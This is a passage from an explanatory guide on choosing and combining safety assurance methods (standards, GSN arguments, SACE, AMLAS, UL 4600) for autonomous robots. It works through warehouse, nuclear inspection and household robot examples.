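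*Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots* (Yan, Foster and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to automate much of the renewal for ordinary control software. Engineers write requirements in a restricted form of English, and tools translate them into formal statements, check them against a model of the software and put the results into the assurance case. When the model changes, the tools can repeat the checks. One of the paper's case studies is a mail delivery robot. The approach covers models of control software, not neural networks, so the parcel robot's developers could use it for the controller that enforces no-waiting zones but not for the learned planner.

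### What to record in service

ISO 21448 requires manufacturers to monitor systems in the field, which can include checking whether the risk estimate they made at release was accurate. Counting accidents is too slow for this. At one dangerous failure per million hours, the fleet of 100 robots would have 0.73 failures a year on average. A fleet with three times that failure rate would still have about an 11% chance of no dangerous failures in its first year.

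For earlier warning, the developers need safety performance indicators, like those in UL 4600, based on events that happen more often. The parcel robot could record how close it came to people, how often its protective stop activated, and when it left its operating domain. If the safety case assumes ten stops an hour and an update raises this to 30, the developers can find out on the first day. They also need the hours and encounters behind each count, because five close approaches in 100 encounters is a much higher rate than five in 100,000. Each record should include the policy version and the conditions that the safety case depends on, such as lighting, floor and crowding. Dong and colleagues recommend continuously re-estimating the main quantities in the reliability calculation, which for this robot would include the share of encounters in dim light.

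A robot that fails to detect someone will not record a close approach to that person, so its own records will be incomplete. Reports from staff and visitors can fill part of the gap, and so can random checks of recordings from a separate camera. For the checks to have any effect, the developers must decide before deployment which results would make them slow the robots down, restrict them to fewer corridors or withdraw them, and who has the authority to do it. HORIBA MIRA likewise treats responding to monitoring data as a separate activity from collecting it.

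## Choosing and combining methods for three example robots

Developers usually need to choose an assurance method for each safety claim rather than one for the whole robot, because "the robot stops before it reaches a person" and "the robot doesn't wait in front of a fire exit" may depend on different parts and need different evidence. The team therefore starts with the list of hazardous scenarios, turns each one into a claim and notes which part of the robot the claim depends on. It then discards the methods that can't support the claim and compares the rest on cost and convenience. If no method remains, the team has to change the design, narrow the operating domain or keep the robot out of service.

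| Question | What the answers favour | Can it rule a method out? |
|---|---|---|
| Does the approver accept the method? | If the approver expects a certain standard or a safety case, start there. If nobody has to approve the robot, hire an independent assessor anyway | Yes |
| Does a learned part carry a safety function? | No: an established functional safety standard. Yes: AMLAS and probably outside assessment, or a conventional replacement | Yes |
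| Can the team specify safe behaviour? | Fully: a standard, a conventional check or a proof. Partly: SACE's decision analysis and an explicit argument. Not at all: a narrower task | Yes |
| Is there a safe state to fall back to? | Always the same one: a protective stop. Depends on the situation: a minimum risk strategy. None: a different design | Yes |
| Can the team get the evidence? | Yes: direct tests of the claim. No: a weaker claim, backed by a separate safeguard | Yes |
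| How open is the operating domain? | Closed: a standard and a short argument. Open: autonomy-specific guidance and monitoring in service | Rarely |
| How often will the model change? | Seldom: evidence about the policy itself. Often: safeguards that work whatever the policy does | Rarely |
| Are the skills, money and independent assessors available? | Yes: any suitable combination. No: a simpler robot that needs less assurance | Only if an assessor is compulsory and none is available |

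### Criteria that rule a method out

An approver's requirements can exclude a method that is technically sound. *Compliance with Standards or Claim-based Justification?* (Guerra and Sheridan, 2014) describes the British nuclear industry, where operators must produce safety cases. At the time, the regulator's principles for safety software required both "production excellence", which includes following accepted standards, and an independent examination of the finished product. A GSN argument unsupported by compliance with standards would not have met these requirements, nor would a certificate of compliance alone.

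No comparable body approves other robots. *Humanoid Robots In The Home*, a lawyer's commentary published on Mondaq, finds no coherent American regulatory framework for humanoid home robots. Their developers may use any method, but nobody is required to tell them if it is a poor choice.

If one of a robot's safety functions is learned, the established standards are not sufficient for that function, but the robot's brakes and emergency stop button can still follow them. Similarly, a team may be able to specify how hard a gripper may squeeze but not which objects it may hand to a child, so the two claims need different treatment.

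A team can easily answer the question about a safe state too quickly. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a self-driving taxi that dragged a pedestrian across a San Francisco street. Its perception software misclassified the situation, and its planner began to pull over when the car should have stayed still. Pulling over is a sensible fallback for most faults. If the right fallback depends on the situation, choosing between fallbacks is a safety decision that the team has to analyse like any other.

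A robot may have too little operating evidence to support a safety claim, even when everyone agrees on the method. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* describes a pilot at a BMW plant in which a humanoid robot moved more than 90,000 metal parts in about 1,250 operating hours. If it had no dangerous failures in that time, the pilot would support, with 95% confidence, a limit of about one dangerous failure in 420 hours. PL d is about 2,400 times stricter, and showing it this way would take one robot several centuries of operation without a dangerous failure. BMW also added safety barriers and partitions, which were a much quicker way to protect people.

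### Criteria that only weigh

Autonomy-specific guidance is more useful when the operating domain is open, but a standard can still cover the protective stop of a robot that works in the street. Developers sometimes use the level of autonomy as a shortcut for deciding which guidance to apply. McDermid and colleagues advise focusing on risk instead, because a car that shares control with its driver is difficult to supervise and take over, so it may be more dangerous than one that drives itself.

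Frequent model changes are a reason to prefer safeguards outside the policy, but with any method the team must know which version it tested. Guerra and Sheridan compare two kinds of industrial instrument with missing paperwork. The first has years of good service, but its maker has lost the development records. Tests, analysis and field data can partly replace them. The second was developed haphazardly without proper version control, so nobody can connect a good test result to the instrument on sale. A robot developer can compensate for a supplier's missing training records in much the same way, at least for a modest claim, but not if the supplier changes the model without notice.

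The skills needed are harder to judge from the documents. The Safety-Critical Systems Club leaves staff competence out of its objectives and assumes that developers already apply general safety standards. In its publicity leaflet, it expects users to rely on their own knowledge, skill and judgement. A start-up with no safety engineer could download the guidance for free and still be unable to use it. McDermid and colleagues reported in 2024 that people had more experience with AMLAS than with SACE, so outside help may be easier to find for the learned component than for the whole robot.

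Hiring an assessor doesn't fully solve this problem. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2021), in *Safety Cases*, mention earlier research on the imbalance in skills between developers and assessors. Under UL 4600, the outside assessor mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and traceable, according to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*. People inside the development team do the technical assessment. The assessment report leaves out the contents of the safety case, so a warehouse operator who wants to read the argument should require access to it in the purchase contract.

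### Why a total score can mislead

A plan can score 0 on one of the eight questions and still get the highest total if a team adds up the scores in a spreadsheet, as many teams would. Suppose a team scores two plans for an inspection robot from 0 to 10 on each question. Plan A gets 9 on seven questions and 0 on the safe state, because the robot can only cut its power and would then be stranded. Plan B gets 7 on every question, so Plan A wins by 63 points to 56.

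Weighting the scores doesn't fix this. Plan B would win only if the team more than doubled the weight of the safe state, and a few more questions on which Plan A did well would put Plan A ahead again. Adding scores lets a strength on one question make up for a weakness on another, but cheap tests and a cooperative regulator don't help recover a stranded robot.

A better procedure is to treat the first five questions in the table as pass or fail for each claim, and to compare only the options that pass. The team still has to judge what counts as a pass. It should write down those limits before it knows which options would pass, because it may be tempted to relax a limit that excludes the cheapest plan.

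### The three approaches side by side

In this table, "GSN argument alone" means a structured argument with neither a standard nor autonomy-specific guidance behind it.

| | Standards-based process | GSN argument alone | Autonomy-specific guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it supplies | Activities and measures graded by risk | A way to set out claims, reasoning and evidence | Activities, topics or objectives for robots without an operator |
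| Acceptance | Widest; harmonised standards also bring a legal presumption of conformity in the EU | Useful where the approver wants a safety case, but rarely enough | Growing, but no legal presumption in the EU |
| Learned safety function | Poor fit until the new specifications are ready | Can present the evidence but doesn't produce it | AMLAS and AMLAS-RL give a process |
| Dangerous decisions when nothing has broken | Mostly left to the developers | Covered only if the authors think of them | The main strength, especially of SACE |
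| Open operating domain | Works best with stable, well-understood conditions | Makes assumptions visible | Covers the domain, its boundary and what lies outside |
| Amount of evidence | Numerical targets for hardware, graded measures for software | Left to the authors | Mostly left to developers and assessors |
| After a model change | Repeat the affected activities | Trace which claims the change affects | UL 4600 covers later operation; SACE stops before deployment |
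| Skills | Functional safety | Argument and critical review | Safety engineering and machine learning |
| Worst gap if used alone | A compliant robot waits in a fire exit | A tidy diagram rests on worthless tests | The protective stop has no reliability target |

To fill these gaps, a developer can combine a standard for the conventional protection, autonomy-specific guidance for the decisions and a GSN argument to connect the results. Car makers are also moving toward combining standards. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* describes the two main road vehicle safety standards as insufficient for highly automated cars and adds UL 4600 and ISO 5083 to them.

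Guerra and Sheridan found that combining a standard with direct claims about the product helped even when the reliability target was modest. Following the standard made suppliers produce documents that were later needed to support the claims, and the claims covered behaviour that the standard didn't address. Guerra and Sheridan consolidated their examples from their own consulting work, so the examples show how a combination can help but not how often it does. Combining methods also costs more, which is a reason to use each one only for the claims that require it.

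### Three robots and their answers

The robots below are illustrations, with figures chosen to make the reasoning concrete.

| Question | Warehouse robot | Inspection robot | Household robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approver | Usually the manufacturer, using known standards | Nuclear operator and regulator, who expect a safety case | Unclear in the EU; no general approval in the US |
| Learned safety function | No | No, if a conventional controller handles every fallback | Yes, unless the hardware limits the harm |
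| Safe behaviour specified | Yes, for the serious hazards | Yes, in mapped rooms | Only force, speed and distance |
| Safe state | Stopped, with some exceptions | Outside the room | Depends on what the robot is holding or touching |
| Evidence | Available | Available for a few kinds of room | Not available |
| Operating domain | Mostly closed | Closed, but harsh | Very open |
| Model changes | A few a year | Rare | Frequent, and controlled by a supplier |
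| Skills and assessors | Easy to find | Expensive, but available | Scarce |
| Decision | Deploy | Deploy in a narrower domain | Do not deploy yet |

### A warehouse robot with a certified stop

This robot carries tall loads at 1.5 metres per second among trained staff. A learned planner with fixed parameters chooses its routes and waiting places. A laser scanner and a safety controller, rated at PL d, stop the robot when someone comes too close, whatever the planner does.

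The developers should use ISO 13849-1 for the protective stop, since it prevents the worst injuries and both buyers and inspectors know the standard. They need only part of SACE for the planner. SACE's decision analysis reveals harms that the stop can't prevent, such as waiting in front of a fire exit or blocking an aisle as a forklift approaches. A conventional controller can enforce no-waiting zones in both places.

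The analysis may also show that the protective stop creates a hazard. An unsecured box starts to tip forward when the braking deceleration exceeds *gb*/*h*, where *g* is 9.8 metres per second squared, *b* is the horizontal distance from the centre of gravity to the front edge, and *h* is the height of the centre of gravity above the deck. For a load 0.4 metres deep with its centre of gravity 1.4 metres up, that limit is 1.4 metres per second squared. Braking at 1.5 metres per second squared could therefore tip the load onto the person the stop is meant to protect. The developers could strap the load down, limit its height, or reduce the braking to 1.2 metres per second squared, which would add about 0.6 metres to the protective distance.

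The decision is to deploy the robot, supported by a GSN argument of a few pages that links the assessment of the stop to the controls on the planner. The developers should log how often the planner's decisions trigger the stop, and repeat the planner's tests after each update.

The developers reject ISO 13849-1 alone because a robot that stops perfectly can still wait in the wrong place. A GSN argument alone would give the buyer no performance level to check. Replacing the scanner with a learned camera detector would save some hardware, but it would make a trained model a safety function that the developers would need millions of hours to justify. Full conformance with UL 4600 would take a lot of effort on topics that mostly concern public roads. Applying every stage of AMLAS to the planner is also hard to justify, since conventional controls handle its most dangerous choices. Clear requirements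 and an independent test of the planner are enough.

This decision holds only for the warehouse. Abeywickrama and colleagues report that the regulators at the Manchester workshop were concerned about people reusing robots for tasks beyond their original safety limits. If a customer wanted the same robot to restock a shop during opening hours, with children running between the shelves, the developers would have to choose the methods again from the start.

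### An inspection robot that may not be able to stop safely

The second robot photographs equipment in rooms that contain radioactive material. A learned planner chooses where it drives and what it photographs. The rooms are locked and have no people in them during inspections, so stopping the robot doesn't protect anyone in front of it. The greater danger is that the robot gets stranded and someone receives a dose of radiation fetching it.

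The robot's safe state is therefore to be at the charging station outside the room. When something goes wrong, a conventional controller should drive the robot back along the route it recorded on the way in. Other machines use similar fallbacks. Hawkins and colleagues mention satellites that enter a "safe mode" to protect basic functions such as power and communication. An underwater robot discussed at the Manchester workshop returns to the surface if its battery runs low or a fault occurs.

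The controller must also start the retreat early enough. If the robot is 90 metres from the door, drives at 0.5 metres per second and uses 100 watts, the trip takes three minutes and 5 watt-hours. Starting when 10 watt-hours remain provides twice the energy needed, but an old battery's lost capacity could easily use up that margin, so the team should measure the battery's real capacity regularly.

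Retreating can also do harm, as pulling over did in San Francisco. If a hose has caught on the robot, driving away could tear the hose loose and spread contamination. The controller should stop the robot if the wheel motors work unusually hard, then wait for staff to look through a camera. A cable and winch can bring the robot back if its motors fail. The winch fits the advice of the workshop's nuclear group to compensate for software errors with hardware measures.

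That group also warned that mapping errors could cause missed inspections. The robot might photograph one pipe twice and miss the cracked one beside it. Collision safeguards would not prevent this. The team could put a numbered tag beside every inspection point and have a simple program check that each number appears in the pictures.

The team can gather much of the evidence in a mock-up. To support a claim that the retreat fails at most once in 1,000 attempts, the team needs about 3,000 attempts without a failure. At five minutes each, these attempts take 250 hours. The mock-up doesn't expose the electronics to radiation, so the team needs to test those parts separately.

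The nuclear operator needs both a standards-based process for the controller and a safety case for the whole robot. SACE's guidance on leaving the operating domain helps in deciding whether the robot should stop or retreat. Formal verification suits the controller because its rules are few and explicit.

| Rejected option | Reason |
|---|---|
| Cutting the power as the only fallback | It strands the robot, and people have to fetch it |
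| A remote operator as the only fallback | Thick walls may block the signal, and an operator who misreads the situation may override a robot that is behaving safely |
| A learned policy for the retreat | Its behaviour is hardest to predict after a fault, just when the robot needs it |
| A functional safety standard alone | It doesn't settle when to stop and when to retreat |
| A GSN argument alone | The nuclear regulator also expects compliance with accepted standards |
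| Use across the whole site | The evidence covers only rooms like the mock-up |

The robot will be deployed in a narrower operating domain. It may enter only locked, mapped rooms that have a single clear way back, are within reach of the winch, and have doorways wide enough for a person to get past the robot if it stops in one. The operator can add other rooms as the team collects evidence for them. Corridors that workers use as escape routes stay outside the domain because the robot could block someone's way out while retreating as well as when stopped.

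### A household robot with a vision-language-action model

The third robot has two arms on a wheeled base. It folds laundry, tidies rooms and carries dishes in response to spoken requests. An outside supplier trained its vision-language-action model and updates it over the internet.

The technology is improving quickly. Market Business News reports that robots made by the company Figure completed 56% of household trials in 30 homes they had never seen, compared with 9% for a model trained without Figure's data on human behaviour. These figures measure task completion and don't show how often the robots behaved dangerously.

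Thirty homes would be too few in any case. Even if they had been a random sample and the robot had behaved safely in all of them, we could only be 95% confident that no more than about 9.5% of other homes contain something that makes it dangerous, such as a particular kind of glass table. Among 10,000 customers, that could be about 950 homes.

Measuring the injury rate would take much longer. A thousand robots working two hours a day would have to run for a little over four years without a serious injury to support a limit of one per million hours. The families in those homes would also be exposed to the danger before anyone knew how large it was.

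The robot has no single safe state. If it freezes after closing its gripper on someone's finger, it keeps hurting them, but if it always opens the gripper, it may drop a hot pan. A fixed rule could help in some cases, such as opening the gripper when it closes further than the object's known width, but that width is often unknown.

According to Mondaq, 1X Technologies' NEO robot works on its own roughly 60–70% of the time, and a remote operator with a virtual reality headset does the rest. The operator can finish folding a difficult shirt but is weak protection against injury. The home's Wi-Fi can fail, and Hawkins and colleagues warn that people are generally poor at monitoring for long periods and often miss the moment to step in.

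Mondaq also recommends clear warnings about the robot's limits, including that it may not reliably tell a child from an adult. Toddlers can't read such a warning, so it doesn't protect them, though it may help the manufacturer in court.

A conventional layer could enforce some household rules, such as staying out of the nursery. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a domestic robot assistant whose developers use model checking, a form of automated proof, to verify its decision-making, including behaviours that users define. It lists diverse stakeholders and changing homes as open problems for that robot. Model checking also needs explicit rules, so it can't show what a vision-language-action model will do.

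The decision is therefore not to deploy the robot in ordinary homes yet. The strongest objection is that older or disabled people could benefit from it now and face risks without it, such as falling while carrying laundry. That is a reason to run closely supervised trials with adults who understand and accept the risk, but not to sell the robot to families with small children.

The developers also reject the available shortcuts. SACE would help them find hazards, but it can't supply the missing evidence. They can't follow AMLAS in full without the supplier's training data. UL 4600 doesn't cover whether the remote operator can keep people safe. A learned safety filter would need the same kind of evidence as the model it supervises, and a GSN argument would contain many unsupported claims.

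Three changes would justify reconsidering the decision. The developers could limit the arms' force and speed in hardware to levels a small child can tolerate. This should come first, because Yang and colleagues mention a lawsuit in which a former Figure safety engineer alleged that the company's robots could strike with more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull. The supplier could agree to keep the model fixed between tested releases. The developers could also restrict the robot to a short list of tasks and test each one against hazards such as a child's hand in the laundry basket.

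The team could sell a much simpler product sooner by putting the arms inside a closed cabinet that folds laundry. A conventional interlock would cut the motors' power when someone opened the door, so the safety of people outside would no longer depend on the model. A child could still climb in and shut the door, so the cabinet would need to detect anyone inside before the arms start, and its door would need to open from within. The cabinet couldn't tidy the living room, but the team could justify its safety with existing methods.

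The assessment of a home robot should cover more than physical injury. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most concentrate on physical safety, while fewer address cybersecurity, standards or social and ethical questions. If a robot receives updates and remote commands over the internet, an attacker could defeat software limits that worked in every test, which is another reason to put the force limit in the hardware.

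### Errors of selection and their signs

| Error | Signs |
|---|---|
| Choosing by familiarity | The team names its method before it lists its claims, and can't name an option it rejected |
| Using guidance as a checklist | Every item has an answer, but none of the answers changed the design |
| Assuring the component but not the robot | The main result is a model's accuracy, and no test includes the brakes, the floor and people |
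| Writing the argument after fixing the design | The argument covers one design, and all its evidence is older than the claims |

Teams have some reason to choose a familiar method, since people make fewer mistakes with tools they know. Familiarity leads to error when a team uses the method for claims it doesn't fit. For example, a machine builder may grade everything by performance level, and a machine learning team may try to solve everything with more test data. Asking someone from the other discipline to propose an alternative is an easy way to guard against this.

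The checklist error often begins with a template. Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish templates that only need details filled in, like a standard will, from those that leave the difficult thinking to the user. They intended their own safety argument templates to support that thinking. A manager can check how a team used a template by asking the team to name a hazard it found that the template didn't mention. If there isn't one, the team probably only filled in the details.

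When different companies build a robot's parts, teams tend to assure each part alone. Yang and colleagues explain that an error early in processing can spread by changing the information that later stages use. A detector that loses sight of a person for half a second may pass its accuracy test, and a planner that speeds up when the path looks clear may pass its own test, but together they can drive the robot into someone. Each hazard should therefore have one person responsible for it across the whole robot, with the authority to demand tests of the complete machine.

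A team that writes the safety argument late misses the chance to make design changes cheaply. Changes like the winch, the cabinet door and the gentler brakes, which made the robots in the examples above safer, cost little during design but a lot once the factory has built 200 robots. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins point out that safety case work always takes money from other safety activities. If that work starts after the last design decision, it can improve the description of the robot but can hardly change the robot itself.
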